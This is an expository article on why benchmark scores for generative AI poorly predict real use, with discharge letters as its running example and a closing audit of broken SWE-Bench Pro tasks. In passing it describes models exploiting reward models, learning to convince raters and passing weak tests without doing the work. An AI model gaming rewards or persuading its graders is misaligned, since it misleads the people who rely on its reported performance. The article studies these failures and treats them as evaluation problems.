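# Evaluating generative AI in context: manual assessment of outcomes when training and use tasks differ

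## What generative AI is trained for, what it is used for, and how it is tested

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content on request. Most systems used at work use a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The same model can draft a letter, summarise a contract and repair a program, although its developers may never have trained it specifically for any of those jobs. They trained it to predict text and then to earn rewards. Testers mostly give it other tasks, such as exam questions and programming puzzles, so a test score is indirect evidence of how well the model will do in real work.

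Older machine learning systems were mostly easier to evaluate, because they were trained, tested and used on the same task. Suppose a hospital wants a program that labels scans as healthy or diseased. Its developers start from scans that radiologists have already labelled, put some aside, and adjust the program on the rest until its labels match the radiologists'. Then they run it on the scans they put aside, which is called held-out testing. If the program gets, say, 94% of those scans right, it should get about 94% of next month's scans right too, provided they come from the same source. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) therefore call the target of such an evaluation self-evident.

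A model has no way to tell causes from mere correlations. This does no harm if the test examples come independently from the same distribution as the training examples, because every correlation that held in training holds again in the test. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, grant that real deployments of ordinary machine learning often break this assumption, but judge the harm to be modest. They think the assumption cannot be made to hold for generative models, because requests and answers can be almost any text, each answer in a conversation depends on earlier ones, and it is hard to say what "the same distribution" would mean.

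A system's use task is the work it is given in practice, with its real inputs, users and requirements. For a model that drafts hospital discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next, the use task is to write a letter the doctor can act on. A training objective is the quantity developers optimise a model for, and none of the usual objectives directly measures whether a doctor can act on a letter.

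### What each stage of training optimises

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most data. Developers run a huge body of text through the model and, at each position, adjust the model to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token. For a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training maximises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. This sum does not measure truth or usefulness, so a model trained on hurried discharge letters scores well by predicting similar letters. The result is a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any particular task.

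Instruction tuning keeps this objective but changes the training text to requests paired with good responses, so that the most likely continuation of a request becomes an answer to it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts with responses written by hired contractors to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them generated by other models.

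Reinforcement learning from human ratings replaces imitation with a reward. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer, and then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In simplified notation, Lambert gives the objective as maximising E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model as it stood when this stage began. The KL term measures how far π has drifted from π₀, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Without a penalty of this kind, optimisation tends to produce answers that score well but aren't good.

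So this stage optimises a prediction of what raters like when they read an answer. A rater judging a discharge letter would not be the family doctor with a patient waiting. Often the rater is no longer a person. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model for its reasoning model R1 on 66,000 pairs of answers, with an earlier DeepSeek model choosing the better of each pair. The team applied preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer exposure risked teaching R1 to exploit the reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes an open training recipe, uses a ready-made reward model for the open-ended qualities that no program can verify.

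Reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks needs no reward model. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or compiles its code and runs tests on it. To train R1-Zero, the precursor of R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and computed an advantage for each one, which is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by the standard deviation of their rewards. Training then made answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output had the required format. The developers of Mellum 2 used only checkable rewards for reinforcement learning. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in their training data had an unambiguous check, so they did not need a noisy reward model. That requirement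 would also have excluded tasks without such a check, such as writing discharge letters.

R1-Zero and the finished R1 started from the same base model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, they scored 77.9% and 79.8%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, they scored 46.6% and 83.3%. R1-Zero's responses were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Someone comparing only the mathematics scores would have thought the two models interchangeable. Both models are now old, and the comparison does not measure real use because IFEval is also a benchmark. It does show that rewarding correct answers can do little to improve other things users need.

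Developers have since moved training closer to use. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of agents that operate desktop software, where fixed automatic checks are hard to write because correctness depends on content and presentation. A second AI agent judges each attempt against a rubric, a written list of criteria with instructions for applying them. If the task is to export a document as a PDF, the judging agent confirms that the file exists, then opens it and compares it with the source. Such tasks are much closer to office work than mathematics competition problems are. However, the training still rewards what the judge accepts under the rubric, so an agent may get no reward for meeting a requirement that the rubric omits.

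Developers also increasingly use knowledge about evaluation tasks during training, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call "training on the test task". The practice does not involve leaked test items, and they do not regard it as malpractice, but they show that it confounds comparisons between models.

### Benchmarks and the scoring of open-ended work

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Benchmarks grew out of held-out testing because it was convenient for everybody to reuse the same training set and test set. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits long used to test models, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats it as essentially solved. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, model rankings in the image-recognition era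 carried over well from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures did not, even between similar datasets. Benchmarks were therefore already better for picking the best model than for predicting its accuracy on other datasets.

Test items for language models usually match neither the training objective nor the user's task. Evaluators test general capabilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and Wang and colleagues call the relationship between those capabilities and performance on specific real tasks "often quite tenuous". Ouyang and colleagues reported early evidence of this gap. Of the requests they sampled from OpenAI's customers, 45.6% asked the model to generate text and 3.5% asked it to classify something. When they trained GPT-3 on two collections of public language-processing tasks, raters preferred its answers to a baseline's less than 30% of the time,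 compared with 73.4% for InstructGPT. Training on human ratings also lowered scores on several public datasets at first, even though raters preferred the resulting answers.

A multiple-choice answer is easy to score. For a letter, a report or a program, evaluators commonly do one of three things.

Evaluators can compare the output with a reference answer. This works well when the answer is a number. For longer text, metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that the output shares with a text a person wrote, so "evidence of a fracture" can score well against "no evidence of a fracture" even though it means the opposite. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, note that such metrics often give high scores to medical summaries that omit key findings, and that the scores agree poorly with expert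 judgement.

When the output is code, evaluators can run it against executable tests. The results are objective and easy to repeat, but they cover only what someone thought to test. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical case of code that works but that users often misunderstand and misapply. Functional tests would not catch this, and they suggest testing legibility too.

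The remaining way is to have a grader score the work, usually with a rubric. The grader can be a person (manual assessment) or another language model (an automated grader). *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) assigns rubrics to cases where there is no fixed correct value to compare against. Evaluators can also combine methods. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, researchers scored AI-written notes from a Swiss hospital using automated metrics, a judge model, and physicians who did not know which system had written each note. All three methods ranked the same system first, but the physicians agreed poorly with one another, which makes the match between methods less reassuring.

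By late 2026, the leading models are very capable and score close to the maximum on many benchmarks. In January 2025, R1 had already scored 90.8% on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores differed very little. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, argues that these differences did not show which model to use, and that people found the real differences in usability and in behaviour over long tasks by using the models. High scores are now common, but it is still an open question how much anyone can infer from them about one particular use.

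### Outcome evaluation, with the discharge letter as an example

How well a test result predicts performance in use depends partly on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on professional exams, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected in 2023 that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats the objection and distinguishes two ways a result can mislead. A flaw in method may make the result wrong even for the test setting, or the result may be right for that setting but a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

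Outcome evaluation assesses whether a system's work achieves the purpose of the use task. An evaluator can inspect the finished work and judge whether it is fit for that purpose, or measure its effects once people use it. The second approach is much rarer. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 in which fewer than 6% took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context.

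Mehri and colleagues worked at the first level. In April 2025, at a Dutch academic hospital, they had GPT-4o summarise 292 hospital stays from the patients' records and compared each summary with the one a doctor had written. Two clinicians, drawn from a pool of eight, scored each pair for completeness, correctness and conciseness without knowing which was which. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the AI's and the doctors' summaries. Both clinicians said they would trust the summary for routine clinical use for 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. Style may explain some of that gap, since clinicians can often recognise AI text. But 20 of the AI summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, which could not be seen from the medians, and half of those 20 left out the clinical course.

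The clinicians also worked without the full patient record, as a family doctor does when reading such a letter. This makes an invented but plausible detail hard to spot, so the fact that they noticed no fabrications deserves less weight than the omissions they did notice.

The three scores may not measure whether a summary is "a letter the next doctor can act on". Chatterton, Chen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 primary-care physicians in California for *Primary Care Physicians' Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries*. The physicians wanted a to-do list at the top, incidental findings that need follow-up, the reason for each medication change, and dates for treatments. A letter could be complete, correct and concise and still make it hard to find a blood test that someone has to order on a particular day.

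The output tested may also differ from the output used. Mehri and colleagues switched off editing for their study, whereas doctors at the hospital now have to review and edit each draft, which could change its quality considerably. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial in Kyoto with simulated patients and a lightweight model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Drafts edited by doctors were better than letters written by doctors alone in most quality domains, while unedited drafts came last. Grading only the unedited drafts would therefore have poorly predicted the quality of the edited letters.

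Discharge summaries also have to arrive on time. *Improving the Timeliness of Discharge Summary Communication* (Glover, Wright and colleagues, 2022) found that one English hospital trust sent 22.6% of 57,367 summaries later than the target of two working days. *Risk factors for hospital readmission in older adults within 30 days* looked at patients who needed follow-up from their family doctor. The practice had the summary on record for 93% of those who stayed out of hospital and 79% of those who were readmitted within a month. Small omissions in the text may matter too. In *Hospital discharge documentation of a designated clinician for follow-up care*, nearly 20% of summaries for stroke and hip-fracture patients going on to other care facilities named nobody responsible for follow-up, and this omission was associated with a 60% greater likelihood of readmission or death within 30 days. The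 last two findings are associations, and a disorganised discharge could cause both the poor documentation and the poor outcome.

The two levels can also differ in the system's favour. In the week Mehri and colleagues studied, the Dutch hospital discharged 1,065 patients, and only 300 of them had a finalised letter from a doctor. The quality comparison covers almost all of those 300 patients and none of the other 765. For some of the 765, a mediocre letter on the day of discharge might have been more useful than a good one that came late.

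## Theory: why a good score on one task need not carry over

Pretraining optimises the probability that a model gives to text people have already written, whereas users care about the text the model writes for them. A model that matched the distribution of good discharge letters perfectly would also write good discharge letters. In *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed that even a slightly imperfect match no longer guarantees good output. They were writing about image models, but the argument uses only basic probability and applies equally to text.

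### Good likelihood with bad samples, and the other way round

Researchers at the time judged an image model by its average log-likelihood on unseen images, by how realistic the images it generated looked, or by a Parzen window estimate of the likelihood. Theis and colleagues argued that these three criteria are largely independent when the data have many dimensions, as images do.

Their main example, which they take from van den Oord and Dambre, combines an excellent model p with a terrible model q that generates only noise. Whenever the combined model m generates an image, it uses p with probability 1% and q with probability 99%. The probability (strictly, the probability density) that m gives to an image x is therefore

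m(x) = 0.01 · p(x) + 0.99 · q(x).

The term 0.99 · q(x) cannot be negative, so m(x) is at least 0.01 · p(x). Taking natural logarithms gives

log m(x) ≥ log p(x) − log 100 ≈ log p(x) − 4.61.

So 99% of the images that m generates are noise, yet its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats worse than that of p (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood when the logarithms are natural ones). This limit doesn't depend on the size of the image, whereas log p(x) grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Even for the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, the log-likelihoods of two models can differ by thousands of nats, so a difference of 4.61 would go unnoticed.

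For a text version, let p be a good language model and let q write gibberish. At the start of each document, the combined model chooses q 99% of the time and p otherwise, so 99% of the documents it writes are gibberish. Yet over a document of 1,000 tokens, its loss exceeds p's by at most 4.61 / 1,000, or about 0.0046 nats per token.

The same averaging also hides more ordinary faults. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token discharge letter states the dose of a drug, and a model assigns the right dose a probability of 10% where a better model assigns it 90%. The first model's loss is higher by log 9, about 2.2 nats, on that token, but by only 0.0022 nats per token over the whole letter. The difference matters a great deal to the patient but barely changes the average.

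The reverse case is a lookup table, a program that stores the training images and returns one at random with imperceptible noise added. Someone looking only at its samples would rate it very highly, but its log-likelihood on new images is terrible, because a new image lies far from every stored one and so gets almost no probability. If q is this lookup table instead of noise, m produces realistic images at least 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood is again within 4.61 nats of that of p.

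Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, found the same problem in text. People who rate sentences one at a time cannot tell that a model is copying its training data or that it can write only a few kinds of sentence. The researchers therefore combined ratings from 20 crowdworkers per sentence with the model's own probabilities, and measured how well a classifier could tell the model's sentences from human ones. They calculated one score from the human ratings alone and another from the combined data, both running from 0 (completely distinguishable) to 1 (indistinguishable). They then lowered the temperature of a model that wrote news headlines, which made it favour its likeliest words. The human-only score rose from 0.58 to 0.92, while the combined score fell from 0.53 to 0.26 because the headlines had become less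 varied. Such a loss of variety would not matter to a doctor who needs one good letter, but it would matter to someone who wants twenty different story ideas.

The Parzen window estimate performs worst. To compute it, researchers draw samples from a model (typically 10,000), centre a small bell curve on each one, and calculate how probable the test images are under the combined curves. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, real training images scored 243 nats and a generative adversarial network, a leading type of image model in 2015, scored 225. Theis and colleagues then sorted the training images into 10,000 clusters with k-means, a simple algorithm, and used the average image of each cluster as a "sample". These averages scored 313, although the k-means model's true log-likelihood is minus infinity. Because the estimate ranks cluster averages above real images, it is not measuring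 how close a model comes to the real data.

### The same model can do well once it has an input

So far the models have generated from nothing, but most users supply an input, such as a patient's record. Theis and colleagues showed that this can rescue the model that generates noise 99% of the time. Let x be the input and y the thing to predict. The combined model now gives the pair the probability

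0.01 · p(x) · p(y | x) + 0.99 · q(x) · q(y | x).

Once x is known, the model's prediction of y is α · p(y | x) + (1 − α) · q(y | x), where the weight on the good model is

α = σ(log p(x) − log q(x) − log 99), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A real image is far more probable under p than under a noise model, so α is almost exactly 1. The combined model therefore classifies images or fills in missing pixels almost as well as p does.

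In text, α approaches 1 within a few tokens. Suppose q picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, so its log loss is about 10.8 nats per input token, while p's is about 3. After just two tokens, α is above 99.99%. A hospital that gave this model a full patient record would get good letters, although anyone who had judged the model by documents sampled without an input would have rejected it.

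The mixture still writes good letters only if q, its bad component, also predicts the patient records poorly. Suppose instead that q predicts the records exactly as well as p does but writes poor letters about them. Now log p(x) equals log q(x), so α is 0.01 and 99% of the letters are poor. The mixture's log-likelihood for record and letter together is still within 4.61 nats of p's. So a good likelihood guarantees neither good unprompted text nor good letters, and poor unprompted text does not rule out good letters. The paper therefore recommends testing a model directly on each application.

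### How often the criteria diverge

These existence proofs use models constructed for the purpose to show that a model can do well on one criterion and poorly on another. They leave open how often this happens with models that people actually train.

There is good evidence that the criteria are often correlated. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found an almost linear relationship between how well language models compress text (their log-likelihood in other units) and their average scores on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ.

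However, they also cite a finding that as few as 39% of individual tasks improve predictably with scale. An average over many tasks can improve smoothly even when the one task a user cares about does not. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a one-billion-parameter model pretrained with different strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the model's parameters small. The version with the lowest pretraining loss, 2.6088, did noticeably worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than versions with losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064. The gap between 2.6088 and 2.6208 is only 0.012 nats per token, although that is more than twice the increase in loss from the gibberish mixture.

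Theis and colleagues themselves mention a study in which image models with better likelihoods fooled human observers more often. They point out that all the models in it had the same training objective, and that the correlation might disappear among models trained in different ways. This caution matters more now because developers put base models through different mixes of imitation, human ratings and automatic checks, so two models with similar pretraining losses may behave very differently. A low loss, or a high score on a related benchmark, is a good reason to shortlist a model, but it doesn't establish how well the model will do a particular job.

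### What optimising a proxy does

After pretraining, developers optimise rewards such as human approval or passing tests, which are measurable proxies for what they want. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) similarly describes benchmarks as substitutes for a "final task" that is hard to measure.

A proxy can improve faster than the goal even when nobody games it. Write the reward for an answer as r = g + e, where g is how good the answer really is for its purpose and e is the reward's error. Now generate many answers and keep the one with the highest r. That answer will probably have a high g, but it will probably have a high e too. If g and e are independent and both follow bell curves, the expected share of the gain in r that is real is

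var(g) / (var(g) + var(e)),

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. If both have the same variance, half of the measured improvement is real. If the errors have twice the standard deviation, and so four times the variance, only a fifth is. The goal still improves in this model, just more slowly than the reward suggests.

It can get worse if training finds outputs with large errors that are easier to produce than good ones. The k-means model is an extreme case, since its makers built it to exploit the Parzen estimate. Gulrajani and colleagues found a similar weakness in the Inception Score, a metric for generated images on which higher is better. Memorising the training set scored 11.3, while a trained generative adversarial network scored 6.49. They therefore distinguish between using a metric to compare existing models, where it may work, and publishing it as a benchmark that developers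 will aim at, where it may fail. They also cite work in which training directly on BLEU or ROUGE, the word-overlap metrics, raised those scores without necessarily raising human ratings.

When the reward is human approval, its errors come from whatever the rater cannot easily see. A rater can quickly tell whether a discharge letter is clear and well organised, but has to search the patient's record to find out that it omits an abnormal blood result. If raters rarely do this, the reward contains almost no information about omissions, and training will mostly improve clarity and organisation. It may even teach a model to convince its raters. Tests can also be wrong, for example when they pass code that the project's maintainers would reject.

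Still, a reliable check has a large advantage, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, help to explain. They study best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best one. For this to work, the model needn't usually be right. It needs coverage, meaning that it gives good answers enough probability for one to turn up within N attempts. Formally, if π is a source of good answers and π̂ is the model, the coverage profile is the probability that an answer y drawn from π to a prompt x satisfies

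π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N.

Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile, meaning a low one, is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. Cross-entropy, the usual pretraining loss, depends on the average logarithm of this ratio, so it can improve while coverage gets worse. They saw this in small models they trained on a graph-reasoning task.

The model described above, whose letters are poor 99% of the time, gives every good answer at least one hundredth of the probability that p gives it, so the ratio never exceeds 100 and the coverage profile is zero for every N above 100. If a program could recognise p's answers, 100 attempts would include at least one of them 63% of the time, and 300 attempts 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning could then make such answers more common. With 16 attempts per question, the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, about 15% of questions would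 yield a good answer to learn from. Without a reliable checker, the model would have no way to find the few good letters among 300.

Mathematics and programming suit this method because, as Sculley and colleagues note, checking an answer in these fields is often much easier than finding one. They say the same even of essays. It seems less true of discharge letters, because checking one for omissions means rereading the record, which is much of the work of writing it. Training should therefore improve performance faster on tasks that are easy to check, and a benchmark made up of such tasks should overstate progress on other tasks. This prediction is about how fast models improve, not what they will eventually be able to do. Better rubrics and judges would make more tasks easy to check.

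### Traces of next-word prediction

Pretraining might also affect how models perform on tasks unrelated to predicting text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Embers of autoregression* with five models that are now old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0). "Autoregression" means predicting each word from the ones before it. They gave the models 11 simple tasks, most of which a short computer program could solve perfectly.

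Their reasoning starts from Bayes' rule. To find the most probable output for an input, a model in effect has to maximise

P(input | output) · P(output).

In a cipher only one output fits the input, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other output, and it shouldn't matter how common the correct sentence is. But a trained model only estimates these probabilities. If its estimate of P(input | output) is above zero for several outputs, P(output) helps to decide between them, and the model will favour sentences that are more likely in general.

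One test used rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. The researchers took ordinary sentences from a news service, replaced some words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the words to make the sentences very improbable. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it made mistakes, it tended to replace improbable words with more probable ones. For example, it decoded "chanted" as "changed" in a sentence about names that were "chanted for security reasons".

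The models were also worse at rare versions of a task. Rot-12 is no harder than rot-13 but much less common online, and GPT-4 got less than 3% of it right. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some versions were harder for the models than others, not that the models could not do them. They found informally that GPT-4 did much better when it could write and run code.

Training on reasoning reduced some of these effects. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model did almost equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks, scoring, for instance, 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters. But when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i",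 the model did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. Output probability still had a clear effect, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

None of these figures describes the models of late 2026, but it is still useful to work out from a model's training where its errors are likely to be. For example, someone grading discharge letters could check especially carefully those for patients whose correct treatment was unusual, since a sentence naming a more typical treatment would be more probable.

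### What has to be true before a score supports a conclusion

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, and a hospital concludes that it will write good discharge letters. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives a general form for such reasoning:

M(F) ∧ A → I.

Here M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of further assumptions, and I is the conclusion. The score supports the conclusion only if the assumptions hold, and stronger conclusions need more of them. For the hospital they would include the following:

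- **Internal validity.** The questions are independent of the model, come independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. This supports only the claim that the model would get about 90% of further questions of the same kind right.
- **External validity.** The result holds up on other relevant question sets and with other reasonable scoring rules.
- **Content validity.** The questions and the scoring rule capture what the task consists of. ImageNet, the best-known image-recognition benchmark, accepted an answer if the right label was among a model's five guesses. "Miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would therefore get full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer.
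- **Consequential validity.** The scoring rule reflects what good and bad results are worth to the people who use them, and the test resembles the conditions of use.

Weather forecasting shows how a carefully designed benchmark can fall short on the last condition. GraphCast, a neural network, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on several key measures of the WeatherBench benchmark. Yet at longer ranges such models often produce blurry forecasts, because blending possible weather patterns lowers the average error. The standard measures also penalise missed storms too lightly. An energy company planning its supply needs to know how uncertain a forecast is, which GraphCast doesn't estimate.

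Even internal validity is hard to secure for language models. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested had detailed knowledge of the standard test datasets on Kaggle, the competition platform where they work or used to work. They suggest treating a test as leaked once someone posts it online or sends it to a model. They think evaluators should stop drawing test items from the training distribution and instead use tasks that are entirely new to the model, which competitions can supply. New tasks help against leakage, but a new competition problem can still be as different from writing a discharge letter as an old exam question is.

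Their rejection of held-out testing for generative AI seems too strong for an evaluator with one particular use in mind. Internal validity requires the test cases to resemble the cases the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, even if they don't resemble the training data. A hospital can take a random sample of last month's patients, have the model write their letters, and get a fair estimate of how the model will do next month, whatever text the developers trained it on. Testing a chatbot this way is harder because what a user types next depends on what the model has just written, so an evaluator can't just replay old conversations with a new model.

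### When people have to do the assessing

It is tempting to go straight from "the model's training and its use are different tasks" to "people must check its work". The full argument has more steps:

1. The available scores come from a task other than the use task.
2. Nobody has shown that performance on the two tasks moves together closely enough for the decision at hand.
3. Therefore somebody has to test the model on the use task itself.
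4. No program captures the requirements of the use task.
5. Therefore people have to judge the results.

Theis and colleagues give a reason to take the lack of evidence in step 2 seriously. They do not support step 4, and one of their own applications, image compression, is a counterexample. When a model is used to compress images, its negative log-likelihood is, in suitable units, the average number of bits that the compressed images take up. A program can compute this number, and the training objective is practically the same as the use task.

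Machine-checked proofs are another case. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is proved, and human graders need not check its correctness. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. If the proof is for a textbook, somebody also has to judge whether students can follow it, which the program does not check.

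For most work, step 4 is true of some requirements and false of others. A program can check that a discharge letter mentions every medicine on the patient's list and names a doctor responsible for follow-up. Writing a program to judge whether the letter explains why a medicine changed, or whether a busy family doctor would find the urgent item in time, is much harder. Separating these two kinds of requirements saves human effort for the ones that need it.

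Step 5 also assumes that people can recognise good work when they see it. Even the clinicians in the Dutch hospital study could have missed something plausible that the model had made up. It may sometimes be better to measure what happened afterwards, such as whether patients got the blood tests they needed, although other causes also affect such results. The evaluator could also have a second language model do the grading, but somebody would still have to check whether that model captures the requirements by comparing its grades with those of competent people or with what happened in use.

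## Audits of benchmarks and comparisons between scores

Several teams have examined how well published benchmarks support the conclusions people draw from them. The largest of these audits is *Measuring what Matters*, in which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for mentions of language-model benchmarks, and found 2,189 matches. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini helped narrow these to 522, and people chose the final 445.

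Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about these benchmarks. They recorded which ability each benchmark's creators wanted to measure, which task they used to measure it, how they scored answers and what they concluded. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the reference answer.

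| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Human ratings for at least part of the scoring | 13.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

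The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. They also found that 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which would not work for scoring a discharge letter. Even a suitable task can have unrepresentative items. AIME, the mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that an AIME score therefore would not predict how a model performs on problems with larger numbers.

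The lack of statistics matters most when two models have similar scores. Suppose they score 80% and 82% on 500 questions. The standard error of the first score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and that of the second is similar. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a lead of 2 points could easily be chance. Comparing the models question by question is usually more precise, because both answer the same hard questions.

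The percentages in the table are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review measures what authors wrote about their benchmarks, and a benchmark may be sound even if its paper does not justify it. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

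Most evaluations also leave out the people who use a model. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. Under 6% covered human interaction and under 10% covered wider context, the figures that Weidinger and colleagues cite. Because the count includes only safety evaluations, it provides little evidence about tests of usefulness. It also predates recent experiments with users, such as a separate medical trial by Bean and other colleagues.

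Rauh and colleagues also describe how tests come to be used for purposes they weren't designed for. Researchers built Winogender and Winobias to study how programs work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers now commonly use both as tests of social bias in general, although they cover only the association between gender and occupation. A good score is therefore no evidence about bias concerning age, religion or disability.

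### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

A benchmark can use realistic tasks and still score them wrongly. SWE-Bench Pro takes its programming tasks from the history of real software projects. A model receives a description of a change and has to edit the code so that it passes hidden tests without breaking anything that worked before. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark to replace SWE-bench Verified, an older one in which the company had found design flaws and contamination. Leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

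An automated filter examined the task descriptions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own judgement before looking at the automated analysis. They marked 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both figures leave out any faults the filter missed.

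The audit describes four kinds of fault. Suppose the task is to let users export a customer list as a file. The tests may be too strict, requiring a function name that the description never mentions. The description may be incomplete, as when the tests require former customers to be left out but nothing in the description or existing code suggests this. The description may also be misleading, asking for commas between entries when the tests expect semicolons. These three faults make a capable model fail and so understate its ability. Low-coverage tests overstate it. If they check only that a file exists, an empty file will be a false pass, meaning work that a scoring method accepts although it would fail in use.

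The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. By the engineers' figures, the model that scored 80.3% could really have solved anywhere from about 71% to 100% of the tasks. The low figure applies if it passed every low-coverage task without solving any of them. The high figure applies if all its failures were due to faults in the benchmark, which is possible because about 25% of the tasks mainly had one of the other faults and the model failed only 19.7%. Both extremes are unlikely, and the calculation assumes that the remaining tasks are sound.

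If the tasks with strict tests or bad descriptions were impossible to pass, no model could score above about 75%. Models evidently pass some of these tasks, perhaps by inferring what the tests require from the project's conventions or by reproducing the project's real solution from their training data. The audit's figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The faults arise because the tasks originally had a different purpose. Developers wrote the descriptions for colleagues, often discussing the change with them at length, and wrote the tests to check one particular solution. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation and now hopes for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Better tests would still not show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has studied that question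 separately.

### Leaked questions and extra practice

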